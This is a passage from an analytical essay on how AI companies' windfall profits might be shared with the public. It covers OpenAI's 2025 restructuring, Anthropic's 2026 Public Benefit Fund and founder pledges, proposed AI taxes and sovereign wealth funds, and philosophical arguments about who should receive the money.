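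OpenAI needed a lot of money to keep up with its rivals, and its cap on investors' returns made that money harder to raise. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, could have cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It can also appoint and remove the company's directors. Its percentage stake falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors, but it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

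Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, as an invented and simplified example, that the old caps would have let investors and employees take a combined $2 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. The table leaves out the possible extra shares and any later dilution.

| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
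|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation is better off than it would have been under the profit cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if OpenAI earns the extreme profits the cap was designed for. The extra shares would reduce that shortfall, but they would have to be a very large part of the company to eliminate it.

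OpenAI did not break a contract, because the nonprofit that stood to receive the money agreed to give up its claim. When the restructuring took effect, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The cap lasted six years and ended before it had cost the investors much, when OpenAI most needed their money.

The law did offer some protection. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI needed them not to object to its plan. An earlier version would have taken control of the company away from the nonprofit, but OpenAI dropped that part after talking to both offices. A distributor organised as a charity would have the same outside supervision, unlike a private company that merely intended to be generous.

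### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. It could add another 2%, at its board's discretion, each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for example to help workers affected by AI.

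Eight days later, Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, so the shares were in the fund before the listing in November. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two documents, found no mention of a vote in the filing, and could not confirm that stockholders had held one. It is therefore unclear whether or how stockholders approved the contribution.

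Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the baseline is $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares to the public. The next 2% therefore becomes possible at $124.50, and further additions at about $187 and $280. For each threshold, the closing price must have been above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the last ten days must be above it too. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At about $120, they were close to the first threshold, and the fund's stake was worth about $102 billion.

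If the board made every addition it could, the fund might receive more than a distributor would under the 2020 formula. On the earlier assumption that a company with A's profit would be worth $40 trillion, Anthropic's share price at that profit would be about 27 times the offer price, high enough for eight additions. The fund would then own about 19% of the company, after allowing for dilution by each new batch of shares. Its part of a $2.5 trillion profit like A's would be about $480 billion a year, compared with $264 billion under the formula. The fund also already has assets, while Anthropic would owe nothing under the formula at its 2026 profits.

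But Anthropic owns the fund, which it set up as a private company instead of a charity to allow more ways of giving. Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out until it approves rules for governing the fund, and according to the S-1, the shares may be given to a third party "or otherwise sold". While the fund holds them, the shares do not count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts, because a company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary has not yet given them away. Anthropic has promised to say more about the fund's governance, but by late November it had not announced when the fund would start paying out.

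Anthropic's board depends less on shareholders than most boards do, because a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This structure may make the board more willing to give money away, but it gives no outsider a right to receive any.

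Anthropic compared the fund to the equity awards that technology companies give their executives, which grow as the company does, and said it was directing that equity to the public benefit instead. O'Keefe and colleagues made a similar comparison with Zuckerberg's options. But an executive has a contract and can sue if the company withholds the shares, while the fund would have to sue the parent company that controls it.

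### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good. Its new "public benefit" fund accounts for only 5% of the company's shares, and the rest of the 20% comes from older pledges by founders and employees (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) uses the last private share price. At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. But Canelakes points out that the S-1 describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients, and they are barred from selling most of their shares, possibly until November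 2027.

The employees' programme is further along. About half the staff take part, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. By one estimate that Canelakes cites, staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may then sit for years in donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants to charities and have no minimum yearly payout.

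At the offer price, the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match came to about $136 billion. The seven founders' $112 billion brings the total to $248 billion, so about 45% of it depends on the founders not changing their minds.

Companies may well keep their promises. Before Google listed in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. They also cite research that found people give more if they have committed beforehand. But 1% is a small sacrifice, so Google's example is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to give 80%.

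### Who could enforce what

The table compares these arrangements with the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

| Promise | Does it bind? | What triggers it? | Who controls the money? | Who could sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, by contract | Profit above 0.1% of gross world product | An outside distributor | The distributor |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025 | Yes, until the parties replaced it | Investors reaching their cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | The nonprofit or an attorney general |
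| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Yes, the Foundation owns them | Nothing for the 26%, a tenfold price rise after 15 years for more | The Foundation's board | The Foundation or an attorney general |
| Anthropic's fund | Only in part, since payouts and additions are optional | A 50% rise in the share price | Anthropic's board | Perhaps some shareholders |
| Founders' pledges | No | The founders' own decision | The founders | Probably nobody |

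The displaced workers could sue under these arrangements only if the contract gave them that right. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals challenge how a distributor manages the money, though this would help only after the company had paid.

Shareholders could in theory sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation bring such a suit if they own at least $2 million of its shares, but it gives no such right to the people the company is supposed to benefit. Shareholders would also be unlikely to sue to make the company give away more of its value.

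Promissory estoppel doesn't help much either, because Anthropic's announcement names no recipient who could claim to have relied on it. A charity with a specific pledge has a stronger case. In November Anthropic promised $50 million through 2027 to a San Francisco Foundation fund for local nonprofits. If the foundation made grants because of that promise and Anthropic then withdrew it, the foundation could cite a definite sum and its own reliance.

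Anthropic could remove most of these weaknesses by transferring the fund's shares to an independent charity and signing a contract to add more at each milestone. This would reduce the flexibility it says it wants, partly because charities aren't allowed to give in some of the ways a company can. Giving the charity a broad purpose would preserve some of that flexibility.

### Whether pledges are meant to ward off regulation

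*Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that both companies call sharing the wealth imperative because AI could disrupt jobs and livelihoods. OpenAI has also proposed a public fund, which governments would have to help create.

Critics suspect that such pledges are meant to discourage governments from intervening, and supporters of the windfall clause cite a similar effect as an advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues write that governments may be less likely to tax a signatory heavily or expropriate it, and that people who expect to benefit from the company's success might press governments to leave it alone. They also tell companies that a clause is better for their reputation than a tax, because they get credit for acting voluntarily.

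The timing of Anthropic's announcement fits this suspicion. Anthropic was preparing for a record stock market listing while the public was becoming more hostile to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). But an honest company would also have had good reason to announce the fund before the listing, so that new investors knew about it when they bought shares.

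Some of Anthropic's other conduct is evidence against the charge. It has said that it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The donation makes it unlikely that Anthropic opposes all regulation. But a company can favour safety rules and still hope to avoid a tax on its profits, so we can infer little from the donation about Anthropic's attitude to sharing them.

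Whatever the company's motive, the public could lose if a pledge replaces a tax. Suppose a legislature plans to take 20% of a company's windfall but drops the idea because the company has promised 10%. The public then receives half as much, and may receive nothing if the company can revoke its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that a sum agreed in advance has to be chosen before anyone knows what the economy will look like.

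Proponents of the windfall clause hoped that signing one would convincingly answer critics who dismiss companies' ethical principles as "ethics washing", because signing would cost something. By that standard, the founders' pledges prove little, since someone who never intended to pay could have made them just as easily. Anthropic's fund is somewhat more convincing because it already holds shares, and it will be much more convincing once people outside the company own those shares. Until then, a legislature has little reason to count the fund as money the public will receive.

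## Taxes, public funds and early shares in ownership

A legislature can tax the profits of every company within its reach and share the proceeds, even if a company would never sign a windfall clause. Nobody has to prove in court that the company made a binding promise. But a later legislature can repeal the tax, and taxes seldom reach far beyond a country's borders.

Politicians and AI companies made several proposals of this kind in 2026. In April OpenAI called for a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to public spending. Five years earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described a tax that could finance one. In June Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, while the Trump administration was considering government stakes. In August Liam Byrne, a Labour member of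 the British Parliament, suggested a fund for Britain.

| Proposal | Who pays | What they pay | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies and landowners | 2.5% of the company's value, in shares, or of the land's value, in dollars | Every year | Adult citizens |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Citizens |
| Sanders, June 2026 | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales | New shares equal to half the company | Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, then with each new issue of shares | People in the United States, as payments and public services |
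| Trump administration's talks | Companies that agree | 1% to 5% of their shares, in OpenAI's version | Undecided | The American public |
| Byrne, August 2026 | Companies that profit with public help | Part of the gain | As the gain arises | The British public |

### What each sponsor thinks people are owed

Altman (2021) predicted that AI would move power from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He therefore wanted to tax companies and land, which would make up most of the value in such a world. minami's *Summary* of the essay gives a yearly rate of 2.5% for both. The tax would apply whether or not AI had made the money. A large supermarket chain would pay the same rate as A, so the tax applies an ordinary distributive standard.

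OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also appeals to a general standard, that everyone should own part of a growing economy, including people who have no investments. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, supports the idea and points out that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill the fund. Elsewhere in the document, which Fortune (2026) quoted in April, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", the last of which comes close to a windfall tax.

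In August, OpenAI gave 14 outside projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). One project will compare ways of taxing an economy with more AI, and another will compare forms of ownership, including public funds. The results are due in 2027, and the proposal costs OpenAI very little until somebody decides who pays.

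Sanders makes a claim specific to AI. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), opens with a principle: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." It describes AI as such a resource because its value comes from books, songs, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations. It adds that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" this work.

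These are two different arguments, and neither leads naturally to equal payments for Americans. If the companies stole people's work, corrective justice requires them to repay the writers and artists they stole from. If the knowledge is a common inheritance, nobody in particular has been robbed, but people outside the United States have inherited it too. The tax also covers chip makers, owners of large data centres and makers of advanced robots, some of which may never have trained a model on anyone's writing.

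President Trump described the idea as a partnership. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that there was so much money in AI that the public could receive "pieces" of it. Hale (2026) quotes a simpler reason in the headline, *'It would make 'em rich'*. These reasons explain why Americans might want shares, but not why anyone would owe them any. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

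In early June there was no legal mechanism for such a plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. OpenAI had gone furthest in the talks, reportedly offering to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity after more than a year of discussions (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Altman also floated the idea of all the leading AI companies giving 5%, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). PYMNTS reported in July that Anthropic had held no such talks (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). In October Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a fund it owns itself.

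At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of the stake's value each year, every American would receive only about $6 a year.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), Byrne proposes that Britain should receive part of the gain when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a company create value. He also intends the proposal to persuade the public to accept AI. He cites May 2026 polling by the Policy Institute at King's College London, in which 65% of the British public thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. The polling measured what people expect, and many of those who expect unfairness might still oppose a public fund.

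Britain also has a different problem from the United States, since most of the largest AI companies are American and the British government can't easily take shares in them. The Institute for the Future of Work thinks Britain should worry first about losing its workers' knowledge and skills, because companies may be unknowingly passing these to foreign AI developers. Most of the British firms it studied did not know what their contracts allowed.

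### Whether AI profits are like oil

Supporters of public funds often cite Norway and Alaska, where the public owned the resource before anyone profited from it. Alaska owns the land under its largest oilfields and charges companies a royalty on the oil they take. Its constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which holds more than $89 billion and pays residents a yearly dividend. Norway's state owns the oil under its part of the seabed and has built up a fund worth about $2 trillion.

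Like oil profits, AI profits might include a lot of economic rent. An oil company with an unusually rich field earns far more than it needs to make drilling worthwhile, and an AI company earns far more than it needs to justify building its systems if nobody can match them.

But no government owned A's systems before A built them. Much of the text they learned from belongs to individual authors, and nobody owns the rest. An oil royalty compensates the public for oil it no longer has, whereas training a model on a novel doesn't use up the novel. The author may lose sales, but that is a reason to pay the author rather than the public.

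A legislature could still declare that part of A's profits belongs to the public. Murphy and Nagel's view that property is a legal convention would allow this, provided the resulting system of property and taxes was just. But the case for doing so would then rest on what makes a division of wealth fair, and calling AI a public resource adds little to that case.

Byrne's plan is closer to Alaska's, because governments control some things that AI companies badly need, including electricity. Byrne says Britain has offered companies such as Microsoft connections to the grid as late as 2033, so an earlier date could be worth a great deal. A government that exchanged an earlier connection for shares would be selling it, much as Alaska sells oil. But the price would reflect the value of the connection, not the size of A's windfall. If A could build in France instead, it would offer Britain very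 little, even if it later earned $2.5 trillion.

### How a tax can leave investment alone

Korinek and Stiglitz favoured taxing rents, but a tax that falls only on rents is hard to design. One solution is for the government to pay a share of the cost of every investment and take the same share of the proceeds.

Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $1.2 billion. The table compares two ways for the government to take half.

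| | Investors' cost | What they receive | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | 20% gain |
| Government pays half of all costs and takes half of the proceeds | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 20% gain |
| Government takes half of the successful company | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | 40% loss |

Under the cost-sharing tax, investors earn the same rate of return as before on a smaller sum, so any project that was worth funding still is. If the government instead took half of the company that succeeds and shared none of the costs, investors who expected these results would not fund any of the ten.

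Norway's special tax on oil works roughly like the cost-sharing version. Companies can deduct their investments immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses. The special tax and the ordinary corporate tax together take 78% of each extra krone of profit, yet companies have kept drilling.

AI would be harder to tax this way. Byrne puts new investment by the largest American data-centre companies at more than £1 trillion, and a government that shared half of it would have to find £500 billion long before it saw any profits. It could instead let companies carry their losses forward with interest, which costs the government nothing at first but does little for a company that fails. A tax like this also misses costs that never appear in the accounts, such as the years a founder worked for almost no pay. An AI company might also move its software and staff, which an oil company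 can't do with its oilfield.

### What happens when companies pay in shares

Companies can pay a tax in shares without using cash, which is convenient for those that make losses. Such a tax also ties the public's income to the success of business. Reboot, a publication about technology, argues that if all Americans held a direct stake in the largest companies, they would see the connection between growth and their own well-being.

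Even a low yearly tax can take a large share of a company over time. The investor Paul Graham calculated that a 1% wealth tax would take 45% of a founder's stock over 60 years. By the same method, Altman's 2.5% tax would give a fund that kept all its shares 22% of a company after ten years and 40% after twenty. After about 27 years the fund would own half, the share Sanders wants to take at once. The original owners could still grow richer if their shares gained more value each year than the tax took.

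If company A were worth $40 trillion, the yearly charge would be $1 trillion of shares, almost four times what A would owe under the 2020 windfall formula.

But Altman's tax falls on ordinary returns as well as rents. A data centre that costs $100 million and earns $10 million a year adds about $100 million to a company's value, so it adds $2.5 million to the company's yearly tax. That leaves the owners $7.5 million, so investors who want a 10% return would not build it.

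Sanders calls his proposal a one-time tax. For companies already above the threshold, much of it would fall on investments made years ago, which a tax can no longer discourage. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right research group American Action Forum, explains how the payment works. To give up a half stake, a company with 100 shares must create 100 new ones rather than hand over 50 existing ones, which leaves the existing owners with half of a company they used to own entirely.

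The bill also applies the tax again whenever a company issues more shares, including shares it gives to employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and private owners each holding half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, and must give the fund an equal number for free. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of that and the new investors own $10 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $45 billion, so they have lost $5 billion even though the investment itself lost nothing.

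To break even, those owners would need the $10 billion data centre to be worth $20 billion. If the company borrowed the money or used past profits, the data centre would need to be worth only $10 billion. The tax would therefore burden young companies most, if they have no profits and can't borrow much. Congress could fix this by letting the fund's percentage fall when a company sells shares for cash, as the OpenAI Foundation's does.

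Another problem is that the $200 million threshold might make the industry more concentrated. A start-up with $190 million in sales might be worth $4 billion, and its owners would lose $2 billion of that if sales grew past the threshold. A large company that has already paid the tax could offer them close to the full $4 billion in cash, so they could do better by selling. A rate that rose gradually with company size, like the bands in the windfall formula, would avoid this problem.

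### Who controls the public's shares

Sanders also wants the fund to influence how the companies are run. The bill would create a commission to vote the fund's shares and place representatives on each company's board. These representatives would promote goals such as workers' welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profit. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from lists provided by leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party.

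The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, would then control about 25%. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. This fits Sanders's aim, quoted in Roll Call, of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

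This does more than a windfall clause to address the worry that A's owners would dominate everyone else. It also gives a lot of power to seven people and the politicians who choose them. American Action Forum expects companies to seek government favours, such as rules that keep out new rivals.

American Action Forum also objects that one owner would have representatives on the boards of competing companies, much as Hua and Belfield worried about a trust with shares in several signatories. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two rivals, because this could weaken competition between them. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same goals. A public fund with non-voting shares would largely avoid the problem, but it would not give the public the control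 that Sanders thinks it needs.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and it went to committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) had recorded no further step by August. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

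### What a fund of AI shares could pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 for each person in America. That is about $350 billion a year. The fund would not be allowed to sell shares to make these payments, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends.

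They could not have done this in 2026. At its late 2026 pace, Nvidia would earn about $245 billion a year after corporate tax. If it paid all of this out as dividends, the fund would receive about $122 billion, or $360 per American. The rest would have to come from other companies, many of which, as Sanders acknowledged, make no profit. A company that paid such dividends would also have less to invest.

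The $7 trillion estimate uses market values from before the tax. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit and which had to give away one share for every new share it sold.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would lose no invested money, because it would pay nothing for the shares. But the fund's value and the payments would fall along with the companies' value. If AI shares dropped by 60%, a $1,000 payment would shrink to $400. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value during that year, so most of the drop would reach families' payments within about a year.

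Norway and Alaska protect themselves against falls in oil prices by investing oil money in other assets. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies outside Norway, so it can keep paying when oil is cheap. A fund that held only AI companies would lack this protection, as would an oil fund that held only oil shares. Alaska also limits what it takes from its fund each year to a percentage of the fund's average value over five years, which softens sudden falls. Its dividend still dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, mainly because the legislature decides each year how much to pay.

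There is a reasonable case for concentrating the fund's investments in AI companies. If these companies become extremely profitable by replacing workers, their shares will rise just as more people need help. The fund would then work like insurance, and low payouts would matter less if AI fell short of expectations and people kept their jobs.

This insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps the developers' profits low. The gains would go to customers and to businesses that use AI, while the fund's shares might be worth little. OpenAI's version covers this case better because its fund would also invest in companies that adopt AI. It would lose less in a crash too, but gain less if a single company took all the profits.

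A fund can also make governments protective of the companies it owns. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could rescue a company with other money, or weaken a safety rule that threatened its profits. If millions of voters relied on yearly AI dividends, Congress would be under pressure to do so.

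### Owning a share before the profits come

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who wrote CIP's critique of the windfall clause, favour acting earlier than most of these proposals would. They support predistribution, which means spreading skills, access or ownership beforehand so that less has to be redistributed afterwards. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the 2020 proposal.

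They argue that by the time a company owed a windfall payment, its owners would control a larger part of the world economy than any private company ever has, and could use that power to overturn the promise to pay, get around it or ignore it. The owners would also have less reason to compromise with workers they no longer needed. Inequality would weaken ordinary people's political influence, making inequality harder to reduce.

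Besides the Bell System, Huang and Manning cite the British East India Company, which had its own armies until the Crown took it over, as a sign that governments would step in before a windfall. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that A could ignore its promises, because a state strong enough to nationalise A should be able to make it honour a contract or pay a tax. Their best answer is that the clause is unnecessary if governments remain strong and won't work if they become weak. But a government might be able to enforce a contract A had already signed even if it lacked the votes to pass a new tax.

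Their suggested measures include these:

- AI companies could sell shares to the public, and the people whose labour goes into AI could receive better pay and more bargaining power.
- Countries could pool computing power and invest in training, so that more people could help build AI.
- Developers could support more languages before they release a system, and governments could pay for the internet access that people need to use it.
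- Public money could favour AI for health, education and farming, and tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them.

Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if nobody earned a windfall. Huang and Manning admit that some have drawbacks. For example, tax incentives for AI assistants that anyone can use might slow down more productive uses in large firms. Huang and Manning also accept that redistribution may still be necessary, and present their measures as a complement to it.

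Predistribution can do less for people if their work loses its value. Training helps a translator who can move to another job, and better tools help a nurse treat more patients. If A's systems did every job better and more cheaply, neither the training nor the tools would bring in a wage. In an essay that Roll Call quotes, Amodei similarly says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, which governments could pay for by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains.

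Ownership is the part of predistribution that could still work, because shareholders receive dividends whether or not anyone needs workers. But selling shares to the public mainly helps people with savings. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let ordinary investors buy its shares, but that is of little use to people with no money left at the end of the month.

Governments could give shares away instead, but people who need money may sell them too soon. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry ended up with a few rich owners. Alaska avoids this problem by paying residents a dividend from a fund whose assets they can't sell individually.

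The amount of money needed is also a problem. To pay every American $15,000 a year at a 5% payout, a fund would need about $100 trillion, more than 14 times the value of the one Sanders proposes. No government could buy that much in advance, so it could only buy shares while they were cheap and hope they rose.

Suppose A, B and C are each worth $1 trillion during the race, and the American government buys 10% of each for $300 billion in total. Because it buys shares in all three at the market price, it doesn't need to know who will win or have a special claim on anyone's profits. If A wins and distributes its yearly profit of $2.5 trillion, the government receives $250 billion a year, nearly as much as a distributor would receive under the windfall formula. Taxpayers would have risked about $880 per American, and every American would receive about $735 a year. That is a very good return on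 the investment, but it would not replace a salary.

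## Who should receive the money

A government that taxes AI companies or buys their shares will mostly pay its own citizens, but a company that signs a windfall clause could pay anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of recipients open. They asked whether the money should be divided equally among countries or among people, and whether poorer countries should get more or be paid sooner. People who agree that a company must share its profits can still disagree about who should receive them.

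### Four ways to divide $488 billion

Under the 2020 formula, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion a year. There are at least four plausible rules for dividing this money:

- Equal payments: every person receives the same amount.
- Priority to the poorest: the people who have least receive money first.
- Compensation according to loss: people receive money in proportion to the income that AI has cost them.
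- The most good per dollar: the distributor funds whatever improves lives most, whoever benefits.

| Rule | Who receives the money | Amount each per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments worldwide | 10 billion people | $49 |
| Equal payments in the United States | 360 million people | $1,360 |
| Priority to the poorest | The poorest 1 billion people | $488 |
| Compensation according to loss | 400 million displaced workers | $1,220 on average |
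| The most good per dollar | Whoever the best programmes reach | No fixed amount |

The figure for displaced workers is based on a world workforce of four billion and a guess that AI takes the jobs of one in ten. If AI took half of all jobs, the average payment would fall to $244.

Equal payments are easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but $49 is very little. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month around the world in January 2025 (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*), so $49 would pay for less than two and a half months. Delivery would also be expensive. If each payment cost $5 to send, delivery would use up about a tenth of the money.

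Much also depends on whether "equal" refers to people or to countries, which Dennis and colleagues list as an open question. An equal split among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each country $2.5 billion. At today's populations, that is about $1.70 per person in India and about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu.

The poorest people would gain far more from each dollar. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that one in ten people live on less than $3 a day. Receiving $488 would raise an income of $3 a day by about 45%, whereas $1,360 would raise an American income of $60,000 by about 2%. The $3 is adjusted for local prices but the $488 is not, so the real gain in a poor country would be even larger.

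The payment might be enough to end poverty of this kind. If the poorest billion people lived on an average of $2 a day, lifting them all to $3 would take $365 billion a year. But the distributor would have to know what each person earned, and people whose payments fell by a dollar for every dollar they earned would have little reason to earn more. A flat payment to everyone in the poorest districts would avoid both problems, though some of the money would go to people who were less poor.

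Compensating workers in proportion to their losses gives very different results. Suppose the 400 million displaced workers lose an average of $10,000 a year, or $4 trillion in total. The payment would cover about 12% of this. An accountant in Munich who used to earn $40,000 would receive about $4,900, and a garment worker in Dhaka who used to earn $3,000 would receive about $370. This makes sense if the money repays a debt, but not if it is meant to help those in greatest need.

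Losses can also be hard to trace. O'Keefe and colleagues note that if automation reduces employment in rich countries, people there may buy fewer goods from poor ones. A garment worker in a poor country could then lose her job because demand fell, even though her own work had not been automated.

The last rule, to do the most good per dollar, might not involve paying individuals at all. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good than giving people the same amount in cash. But GiveWell's comparisons are for much smaller sums. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Even if a distributor could prevent all these deaths for $5,000 each, it would spend only $3 billion, less than 1% of the money.

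After that it would have to fund things that do less good per dollar, or pay for public goods such as medical research, which cash recipients have little reason to buy for themselves. Cash for very poor people would probably soon be among the best remaining options. At this scale, doing the most good and helping the poorest may lead to similar spending.

### Whether justice stops at the border

The table shows that limiting equal payments to Americans makes each payment almost 28 times as large. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a limit can be just.

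John Rawls accepted a limit of this kind. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of societies, which he called peoples, agreeing on rules for dealing with each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains, these representatives don't know how large or rich their people is. They do know that it has enough to maintain decent institutions, which Rawls thought was all they would need. They would agree on eight principles, such as keeping treaties, honouring human rights and fighting only in self-defence. The eighth is a duty to help peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. None resembles the difference principle, which Rawls applied only within a society.

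The duty to help ends once a society can govern itself decently, however much richer other societies are. Rawls imagined two equally wealthy societies, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a slower life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and he thought it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second.

This example fits AI badly, because most countries never had a realistic chance to build A's systems. Charles Beitz, a political philosopher, also objected that a people is not like a person, since a child born into the poorer society did not choose the slower life.

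Beitz and the philosopher Thomas Pogge thought Rawls's own reasoning should have led him to apply the difference principle beyond a single society. Rawls applied it to a society's main institutions because they divide the advantages of cooperation, and world trade divides them too. Beitz concluded that people who choose principles of justice should not know their nationality. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class.

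In the earlier example, a 60% tax on A raised $1.2 trillion for the poorest 100 million people in its country. Beitz and Pogge would start with the poorest people in the world. Shared among the roughly 830 million who live on less than $3 a day, the same sum would give each about $1,450, more than they now live on in a year.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections to extending the principle in this way. Brian Barry argued that trade alone doesn't create duties of fairness, since the spice trade did not make East and West a single cooperative enterprise. Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel thought a state owes its citizens a special justification because it forces them to obey its laws. David Miller argued that shared nationality matters morally, so principles that are right within a nation may be wrong for the world.

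Blake and Nagel's objection is probably the most serious, but it might not exclude foreigners completely. Suppose a trade agreement requires Kenya to enforce A's patents. Kenyan courts would then stop local firms from copying A's technology, and Kenyans would live under coercive rules that help make A rich. They could reasonably ask what they get in return, even if they are owed less than the full difference principle would require.

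Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, argues that even discussing rich countries' duties to poor ones as assistance is a serious error that harms the poor. In his view, rich countries uphold economic rules that help to keep other countries poor, so they owe more than generosity. Union Minière's cheque raised the same disagreement in the Congo about whether such payments are gifts or debts.

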